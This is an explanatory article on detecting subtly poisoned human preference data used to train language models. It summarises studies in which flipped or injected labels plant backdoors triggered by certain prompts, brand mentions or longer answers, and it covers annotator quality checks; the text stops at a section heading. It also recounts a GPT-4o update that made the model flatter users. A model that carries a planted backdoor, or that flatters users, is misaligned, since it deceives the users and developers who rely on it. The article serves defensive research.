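# Detecting subtly poisoned human preference data: quality control, context-dependent tests and their limits

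## How human preferences train a model and where poisoned labels enter

Human preference data are records of which of two answers a person judged better. Companies that build large language models collect these judgements, often from paid contractors, and use them to adjust how a model responds, including how cautious it is, what it refuses and which of several acceptable answers it gives. Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these records to change how the trained model behaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and uses the term "label flipping" when the adversary can change only the labels. It lists training on human feedback among the exposed stages because developers may gather that feedback from many people. Detection is difficult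 mainly because people disagree about which answer is better even when nobody interferes.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt is "Is a ten-year-old car with a noisy gearbox worth buying?" A language model writes response A, which advises the buyer to have a mechanic look at the gearbox first, and response B, which recommends buying the car without reservation. An annotator reads both and marks A as better. The developer stores this label with the prompt and the two responses.

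The older way of using the record is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides it into four stages. The developer fine-tunes a language model on example conversations, collects preference pairs, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a number for each response instead of text.

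A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these scores to the labels. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label in the record:

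loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Training lowers this loss by raising the score of the preferred response and lowering that of the other.

In the last stage, the developer rewards the language model for high scores but penalises it for drifting from its starting point. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives the best solution to that trade-off. Each response's probability under the starting model is multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. With τ = 0.4, a score gap of 0.8 in favour of A multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4, and the same gap in favour of B divides them by about 7.4. The reward model also scores responses that no annotator saw, so a mistaken preference it has learned can affect responses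 well beyond the pairs that caused it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces each score with β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the language model in training, π₀ is its starting version, and β has the same role as τ. The label then affects the language model directly. Kusaka and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO share the same optimal solution, so a false label is a problem for both.

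### One flipped label in numbers

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.0 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The table shows one training step with a step size of 0.1, treating the two scores as independently adjustable numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Label says A is better | Label says B is better |
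|---|---|---|
| Probability the reward model gave this label | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Score of A after the step | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Score of B after the step | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Probability that A wins, after the step | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Both columns contain the same texts, but flipping the label reverses the direction of the update and makes it larger. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −0.31 for the honest label and +0.69 for the flipped one. This imbalance grows as the reward model scores the right answer further above the wrong one. At a gap of 3, the slopes are −0.05 and +0.95.

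The two slopes always differ by exactly 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the general version of this fact for DPO on simplified models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters up to a normalising term. In these models, flipping a pair shifts its gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, at every point in training. A defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping any given pair could do, without knowing whether anyone flipped it.

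This is also why deliberate flips are worse than random ones. Random flips mostly weaken the preference the model would learn from the honest labels, but someone who chooses which pairs to flip can make the shifts add up in a direction they want.

Honest labels offset poisoned ones only where both cover the same kind of pair. If 99 labels on a given kind of pair favour A and one favours B, they balance where σ(gap) = 0.99, and the reward model still prefers A by a wide margin. But if every flipped pair contains a phrase that no honest pair contains, little in the honest data offsets the flipped labels when the phrase is present. A large enough model can then fit one preference with the phrase and the opposite preference without it, so the poisoned share alone is a poor guide to the harm.

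### Who can corrupt the data

Paid annotators have the most obvious access to the data. Kusaka and colleagues assume an annotator who receives a fixed prompt and two fixed responses and controls only the label, which they consider arguably the most realistic case. Some annotators control more, as in the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, still a common research dataset, where the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two responses. Rando and Tramèr therefore study an attacker who controls the prompts and the labels, while a language model writes the responses. They suggest that having different people write the prompts and rank the responses would make the process more robust.

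A labelling supplier recruits the annotators and delivers the finished records, so a dishonest employee there, or an intruder, could in principle alter prompts, responses and labels across many annotators' work. The documented failures are more mundane. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and machine-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many still got paid. Quality control that misses gibberish is unlikely to catch a false label on two well-written responses.

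Developers who want to avoid the cost of annotation often download public datasets, and the publisher of such a dataset, or anyone who can contribute to it, can add whole pairs. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, study this route with an attacker who reuses existing prompts but supplies new responses and their labels. In one of their two datasets, preferences are inferred from Reddit votes, so the annotators are whoever voted. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes this kind of injection from label flipping, where the attacker must work within a fixed set of comparisons. NIST recommends that publishers of web-scale data post cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file that a downloader can check. Downloaders can use a hash to detect tampering after publication, but not poison that was in the original release.

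Preference labels can also come from users of a finished product. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) consider a chatbot user who chooses the prompts and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The user can influence the response through the prompt but cannot write it. Each click rates one response instead of comparing two, and some training methods accept such ratings directly. Companies train on these ratings. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

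### Poison, noise, bias and minority preference

That update went wrong without any attacker. The model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company attributed the shift to a combination of changes and thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified it. A strange preference in a model can therefore have causes other than sabotage.

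Label noise consists of wrong or arbitrary labels that are not meant to steer the model. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) traces it to inattention, unclear guidelines and error. Annotators who take shortcuts also add noise. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the thousands of contractors OpenAI relies on to improve its models lost the work for having AI do it. Noise can also come from people who have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random replies.

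Annotator bias is a systematic tendency, and the annotator may be unaware of it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, examine two common forms: a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, and a preference for responses that agree with the user. Like poisoned labels, biased labels push the model consistently in one direction.

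A sincere minority preference is not an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, for the finding that preferences about model behaviour are subjective and depend on context. A developer who deletes every label that departs from the majority will also delete these sincere judgements.

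Poisoning differs from error or bias in its intent, which the record does not include. Take the label "B is better" in the car example. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, may favour confident answers, may sincerely find advice to see a mechanic useless, or may be working for a car dealer. The stored data are identical in all four cases. Researchers have used the same kind of label change to represent both innocent bias and poisoning. To simulate innocent length bias, Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the labels in a training set so that they favoured longer responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, that flipped selected labels to make a reward model prefer longer responses.

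Comparing many labels can help separate some of these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing annotators the same item again, rewording it, or changing the order of the responses, since people without a real preference tend to contradict themselves. Developers can also mix in gold questions, which are items with a trusted answer. But an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent, and so will a disciplined attacker. Proof of intent, if it exists, will usually have to come from outside the labels, for example from account records or payments.

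### Subtle poisoning and the arithmetic of detection

Here, poisoning is called subtle when each corrupted pair looks plausible to a reader and the corrupted share is small. The effect may also appear only in some contexts. Baumgärtner and colleagues limited their additions to 1–5% of the preference data, and their planted responses closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. Label flipping can be even harder to spot because every text in the dataset is genuine. When two responses are about equally good, a flipped label looks like ordinary disagreement.

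A trigger is a feature of the input, such as a phrase, a date or a topic, that switches on an implanted behaviour. A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr describe a poisoned reward model that scores the safe response above the harmful one on an ordinary prompt but reverses the order when the prompt contains the trigger. According to NIST, the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would encounter the behaviour by accident and become suspicious. But poisoning does not require a backdoor. Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger word and aimed to make the model mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, in its answers generally.

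Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds.

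When poison is rare, a detector is usable only if its false positive rate is low. The simplest check flags every label that a trusted reward model disagrees with. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model on clean data that agreed with 73% of the human labels in a clean test set, a strong result at the time. With that model, the check would flag about 27% of honest labels. In a set of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned ones, it would flag about 26,700 clean pairs, so even if it caught every poisoned label, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer would find nothing in the flagged pairs themselves to distinguish poisoned labels from honest disagreements.

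Developers can look for poisoning in the data before training or in the model afterwards. Before training, they have every prompt, response and label, and sometimes a record of who supplied each one and when. They can remove a bad pair before it does harm, but they cannot yet observe the combined effect of the pairs. NIST lists data filtering as a mitigation but warns that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult. After training, developers can measure the combined effect through the model's answers or its internal activity. NIST suggests searching the internal activity for features that correspond to backdoors. Tests of answers cover only the situations someone thought to include. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o update generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked flattery.

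## What a small share of poisoned labels does to a model

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set some preference pairs aside, train on the rest, and count how often the model scores the annotator's preferred response higher on the pairs they set aside. Poisoned labels can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing this accuracy.

### A changed preference behind an unchanged score

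In the fullest demonstration, from 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention one of six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, in either a favourable or an unfavourable light. They tested all twelve combinations of name and sentiment on two datasets. They added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences, the Reddit dataset, equal to about 1% of its 349,000 training pairs. They added 2,000 to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, equal to 4.6% of its 44,000. They also planted responses in the examples for the initial fine-tuning, where these made up 5.1% of the Reddit examples and 2.3% of Anthropic's.

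They then tested the reward models on ordinary held-out pairs and on pairs that matched a planted response against the answer people had originally preferred. The training data contained no pairs of the second kind. The table shows averages over the names, with the result for the reward model trained on clean data before the arrow and the result for the poisoned ones after it.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of pairs | Accuracy on clean pairs | Planted response beats the original favourite |
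|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1% | 72.6% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 89.8% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 4.6% | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22.2% → 87.8% |

The starting values differ a lot. On the Reddit data, even the clean reward model favoured the planted responses 64.7% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written them and Reddit users had written the originals. Working out how much of the 89.8% came from the poison therefore requires comparison with a reference model, trained in the same way on data believed to be clean.

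In the last stage of training, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the picks. After three rounds, Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a model as poisoned if the mentions the attacker wanted had kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of its top-ranked answers. Eighteen of the 24 models met that standard. Favourable mentions were easier to plant. The name appeared in at least 95% of the answers in 10 of the 12 favourable experiments, but in 3% or less in five of the 12 unfavourable ones.

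If a model mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, anyone who read a few of them would notice, yet held-out accuracy did not reveal even this obvious poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that a careful attacker would want the mentions only on certain prompts, but they did not test this.

Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at one defence, in which a clean reward model selected from the poisoned language models' answers. Among answers from early in training, it selected few with the planted mention, though many were available. Once most of the answers contained the mention, it selected those too. The researchers therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using separate sources for the reward model and for fine-tuning. Their evidence is indirect, since they never retrained a language model on the clean reward model's selections.

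### What an attacker can do with labels alone

An annotator who can only choose between two given answers can manipulate the data in fewer ways than someone who writes new ones. In the length attack mentioned earlier, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter model give longer answers (*RLHFPoison*). The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts, and the average length grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. In another experiment, flipping 5% of labels raised the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

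In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the narrower aim of making a reward model favour one particular response. In the most extreme case, flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 in a dataset of 30,000 pairs, was enough to raise the response that the clean model had scored lowest above the others with a 100% success rate. The attack also affected a language model trained with the poisoned reward model. The language model chose a given target response less than 1% of the time before the attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

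The 0.3% figure is largely due to the dataset. The same responses appear in many of its pairs, so the attacker could flip the labels on copies of the target, and each flip promoted the same response. In simulated robot control, where the data lacked this repetition, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% on one task and just over 50% on two others.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with a broader aim, harmful answers on any topic, on three 7-billion-parameter models. When they added a trigger to the prompts as well as flipping the labels, poisoning 0.5% of the data (about 212 of 42,537 pairs) had a marked effect. On one of the models, answers to prompts with the trigger averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, compared with 2.3 when they poisoned the same number of randomly chosen pairs.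 At 4% the score reached 4.2. They estimate that without a trigger an attacker might have to flip as many as 25% of the labels, which they consider impractical.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Aim | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Responses and labels in added pairs, plus fine-tuning examples | Mention a chosen name | 1% and 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers | 5% |
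| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Labels | Favour one particular response | 0.3% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels and prompts | Harmful answers when a trigger is present | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels | Harmful answers in general | 25% |

Among the attackers who could change only labels, the share of poisoned labels ranges from 0.3% to 25%, probably because some attacks face more opposing honest labels than others. Most labels in a harmlessness dataset count against harmful answers, so an attacker who wants harmful answers everywhere has to outweigh them. An attacker who targets a single response or the length of responses meets less opposition, because few labels bear on any one response and safety labels have little to do with length. A trigger in the prompt avoids nearly all opposing labels, so being able to edit prompts makes a large difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues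 conclude that developers should check whether anyone has tampered with the prompts.

None of these shares is a safe limit. Kusaka and colleagues show mathematically that one can start with a set of malicious labels and search for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. The experiments therefore show what share was enough for a particular attacker, who may have flipped more labels than necessary.

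Adding clean data does not reliably prevent a backdoor either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples alone may fail to learn a backdoor, while the same examples can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples make it clear that the trigger sets the poisoned ones apart. The experiments used fine-tuning examples, not preference pairs.

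If 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about twice as many clean pairs as there are poisoned ones.

### Why the average hides a rare change

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 2,300 held-out pairs, the size of the Anthropic helpfulness test set, and a clean model ranks 72% of them correctly. Poisoning reverses the ranking on the 1% of pairs that contain some feature, such as a topic, and changes nothing else. That affects 23 pairs. The clean model had about 17 of them right and 6 wrong, and the poisoned model has 6 right and 17 wrong. In general, if a share f of the pairs reverses and the clean model's accuracy is a, total accuracy falls by

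f × (2a − 1) = 0.01 × 0.44 = 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points, from 72.0% to about 71.6%.

The standard error measures how much accuracy would typically vary from one random test set of this size to another. Here it is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 2,300) = 0.0094,

or 0.94 points, more than twice the drop. The test set would need about 42,000 pairs before the drop equalled two standard errors.

Testing the clean and the poisoned model on the same pairs removes some of this noise, because both are scored on the same hard cases. But training a clean model a second time also changes some of its rankings. If two clean models ranked 10% of the pairs differently, or 230 pairs, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by around √230, or 15, which is more than the 10 correct answers lost to poisoning.

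Yet the change is obvious if the developer looks only at the 23 affected pairs. They would expect about 17 correct rankings and find 6, a gap of nearly five standard errors. The difficulty is knowing which pairs are affected. If the test set happens to contain no pairs with the feature, accuracy does not change.

If a developer splits an already poisoned dataset at random, the test labels will contain the poison too. The poisoned model agrees with these false labels more often than a clean model does, so in the example it would score 0.44 points higher than the clean model instead of 0.44 points lower.

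Wang and colleagues measured a real case with a more common trigger, an everyday question word. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2% on prompts with the trigger and rose from 69.7% to 70.1% on all others. Their averages imply that about a sixth of the test pairs contained the trigger, so overall accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that developers could attribute even a loss of more than 10 points to ordinary disagreement among annotators. That seems to overstate the attacker's chances, since a developer who regularly trains on similar data would probably investigate a loss that large, but a loss of 1.5 points could easily go unnoticed.

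Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much harm a mistake does. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, choosing them less carefully, accuracy stayed at 69.9%, but the share of harmful answers from the final language model rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes this kind of mismatch to accuracy counting every wrong ranking equally, although some do no damage in training and others do a lot. Its proposed measures give more weight to harmful mistakes and usually track the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

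The choice of test pairs also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when its prompts and answers differ from those the reward model scores during RLHF. This applies to the poisoned models of Baumgärtner and colleagues, because ordinary held-out pairs would seldom compare an answer containing the planted name with one that lacks it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself an accuracy benchmark for reward models, concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

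DPO has no separate reward model to test, so developers may benchmark the language model's answers instead. The benchmark score can rise even as the model learns the poisoned behaviour. In October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two models on Anthropic's comparisons with 10% of the pairs poisoned, following the set-up of PoisonBench, a suite of tests for preference poisoning. The poisoned pairs were meant to teach the models to make a negative remark about AI when the prompt was about AI.

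| Model | Planted behaviour, before → after DPO | Helpfulness benchmark, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1% → 30% | 39.4 → 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1% → 7% | 58.2 → 76.5 |

A developer who compared the Qwen model before and after training would see a gain of 18.3 points and have little reason to look further. Because the experiment did not include DPO on clean pairs for comparison, it does not show whether the poison contributed to the gain or reduced it. Each result also comes from a single run.

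The poisoned labels changed the models' preferences much more than their behaviour. After training, both models assigned a higher probability to the poisoned response than to its alternative in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from under 7%, but they still seldom produced the planted behaviour on new prompts. DPO adjusts the relative probability of two given responses, so the model can remain unlikely to write the preferred one. Measuring preferences and sampling answers can therefore give very different estimates of the damage.

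### Poison spread over several training stages

The results so far mostly come from tampering with a single dataset, but developers train a model in stages and often get the data for each stage from a different source. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs, or both, used to train four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

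When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of requests after fine-tuning almost disappeared after DPO or reinforcement learning on clean preferences. This is better evidence for keeping the two data sources separate than Baumgärtner and colleagues had, because these language models actually went through the clean stage. Separation protects the developer only if the preference data is clean.

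When both stages contained poison, the effects combined. The following results are for the smallest model with DPO.

| Poisoned share of fine-tuning refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Compliance when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 1.5% in one stage and 0.5% plus 1% across two as the same total, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. The fine-tuning percentage is of 4,500 examples of refusals, so 0.5% is only about 22 examples. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the preference set, the attack on both stages took about 450 poisoned items and the attack on preferences alone about 640. Splitting the poison therefore took fewer poisoned items than the percentages suggest, though the gain from 92.8% to 100% amounts to 18 answers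 on a test of 250 questions.

With a reward model and reinforcement learning, poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or the fine-tuning data alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one, even when 10% of its preference pairs were poisoned. An auditor who tests each dataset by training on it with everything else clean could therefore pass both datasets and still end up with a compromised model.

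Whether a later stage of clean training helps seems to depend on what it rewards. The clean preference data in these experiments favoured refusing harmful requests, which countered the planted behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that earned higher rewards, and clean reinforcement learning raised its frequency from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training. They planted it through fine-tuning examples, so the result is more a warning about later training in general than evidence about preference labels.

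### Larger models and other training methods

The language models in the preference-poisoning experiments above were all open and had at most 13 billion parameters. Many were also old by the standards of late 2026. The nearest evidence about a commercial model is from Lai and colleagues, who found the same amplification in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Studies of other kinds of poisoning give little reason to expect that size alone protects a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) covers pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text. Nearly the same number of poisoned examples compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. If preference data behaved the same way, the share of poisoned labels needed to compromise a model would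 shrink as datasets grew. Nobody has shown that preference data does behave this way, and preference datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning on average, but the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and its success rate grew with model size. Tests of ability on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

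The training method may matter more than the size. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare the 0.5% they needed for DPO with the about 4% that Rando and Tramèr needed with a reward model and reinforcement learning. They also found that the poison did more damage when training made more passes over the data or used a lower β, which is a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Some newer training avoids preference labels by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Sanderson and colleagues note that this leaves an attacker no labels to flip at that stage, but a program cannot check whether one reply is kinder or clearer than another, so developers still need people's judgements for that.

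## Checking annotators with agreement, gold questions and repeated items

Developers and labelling suppliers check annotators mainly to catch people who click at random or misunderstand the task. They compare each person's labels with colleagues' labels, trusted answers, or the person's own earlier labels. These checks can also expose someone corrupting the data on purpose, but less reliably, because a saboteur may be attentive, consistent and honest on nearly every pair.

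### Agreement between annotators

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators chose the same response. To measure it, a developer gives both people the same pairs, keeps them from conferring and counts the matches. Two people who click at random will also match fairly often, so developers usually correct for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

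Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 73 of 100 preference pairs, and each picks the left-hand response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. Now suppose they label 100 single answers as harmful or harmless and agree on 85, but each labels 90% of them harmless. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and rating scales.

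Low agreement on preference data is hard to interpret. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such data usually have no true label and that researchers have found noise above 20% in many datasets. A single disagreement is therefore almost no evidence against an annotator, but one who disagrees with everyone unusually often does stand out over hundreds of shared pairs.

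### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several annotators have labelled the same pairs, a developer can estimate each annotator's accuracy and the right answers together. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. The developer first estimates each annotator's accuracy by treating the majority vote as correct, then uses those estimates to calculate how probable each answer is. The developer then re-estimates accuracy from these probabilities, and repeats both calculations until the results stop changing.

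Suppose annotators X, Y and Z label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45, X disagrees with the other two on 13, Y on 21 and Z on 21. Measured against the majority, X is 87% accurate, and Y and Z are each 79% accurate.

A vote from an annotator with accuracy a multiplies the odds that the chosen response is correct by a / (1 − a). When X disagrees with Y and Z, X's vote contributes a factor of 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7, and the two opposing votes together contribute (0.79 / 0.21)² = 14.2. The majority is then right with probability 14.2 / (14.2 + 6.7) = 68%, and X with probability 32%. The same calculation gives the majority a 99% chance of being right on unanimous pairs and 87% on pairs where Y or Z stands alone. X's expected number of correct labels is 45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87, or about 85, so the new estimate of X's accuracy is 85%.

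| | Majority vote | After one round | When the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of X | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy of Y and of Z | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| Chance that Y and Z are right when X stands alone | 68% | 59% | 38% |

By the end, X's single vote outweighs the other two. The full method also estimates how common each answer is and allows each annotator a different error rate for each type of label.

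The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If Y and Z secretly gave identical labels, they would always form the majority, so the method would rate both as perfect and count every disagreement as X's error. It also assumes that each pair of responses has a right answer, so it counts a sincere minority preference as an error.

### Gold questions

Gold questions give the developer an answer key for a small part of each annotator's work. The developer scores annotators' answers against the key and reviews or stops paying those who do badly.

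*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer must be nearly certain, because even careful annotators may give the wrong answer to a question that divides people. It must also look like the other questions, or annotators could recognize it and take care only there. To find candidates, Liu, Cai and colleagues scored every pair with a reward model and kept those where the model was most confident, which people could then review. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the recorded labels in the most confident tenth of pairs. A developer who suspects poisoning would need a reward model trained on trusted data, because a poisoned one could supply wrong answers for the gold questions.

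They then recruited 90 people online to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half the group saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same questions with an added line stating which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus by answering both gold questions correctly. The table shows accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

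| Type of gold question | Answered both correctly | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| States which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, people who missed a gold question did worse on the rest of the work, which supports the basic idea. The evidence that hidden gold questions separate people better is weak. The gaps in the two groups differ by 4.1 points, but the standard error of that difference is above 5 points, according to a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent. The seven other comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle close calls.

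### Showing the same pair twice

Repeated pairs test whether an annotator is consistent, without needing an answer key. The developer shows a pair once, waits until the annotator has probably forgotten it, then shows it again and checks whether the choice is the same. Swapping the positions of the two responses the second time also catches people who favour one side of the screen. Someone who always clicks the left response will contradict themselves on every swapped pair, but would look consistent if the order stayed the same.

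Liu, Wang and colleagues model an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The probability that the two labels match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ/2 is how often the annotator contradicts a careful judgement. With δ = 0.02, a fully careful annotator matches on 99% of repeats, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches on 89%. About 27 repeats are enough to catch the second annotator 80% of the time with less than a 5% risk of accusing the first. If careful people contradict themselves on 10% of repeats instead of 1%, the number rises to roughly 100.

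Checking an annotator's labels against an expert's is less efficient when people's tastes differ. Suppose 70% of the population would choose A on a typical pair. A careful annotator and a careful expert then agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the annotator guesses on a fifth of the pairs, agreement falls to 56.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 58%. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would have needed 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per annotator. They remark that a company able to pay for that much checking could hire the experts as annotators instead.

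It is therefore important to know how often careful people contradict themselves, and the rate may be high. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harmfulness ratings, from 0 to 100, that the same person gave to differently worded versions of the same request. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In another dataset, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

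A saboteur who gives a repeated item the same false label both times passes this check. Liu, Wang and colleagues model guessing caused by tiredness or lack of expertise, and they state that they do not assume bad intent.

### Pay that depends on the checks

Companies can tie pay to the results of gold questions or repeats, either through a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or through pay that rises steadily with the score. Both papers analyse how far the company falls short of the result it would get if it could observe effort directly. With a bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. With steadily rising pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 checked items therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with rising pay. The shortfall shrinks more slowly with a bonus because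 annotators who know they will probably pass can ease off until they are just above the threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a threshold still gives the company firmer control over the minimum effort.

These schemes assume that annotators care only about their pay and effort. A saboteur who wants the model to behave differently, or who is paid by someone else, has other reasons to corrupt labels. A bonus can even give the saboteur a reason to answer every gold question especially carefully.

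### What a filter removes

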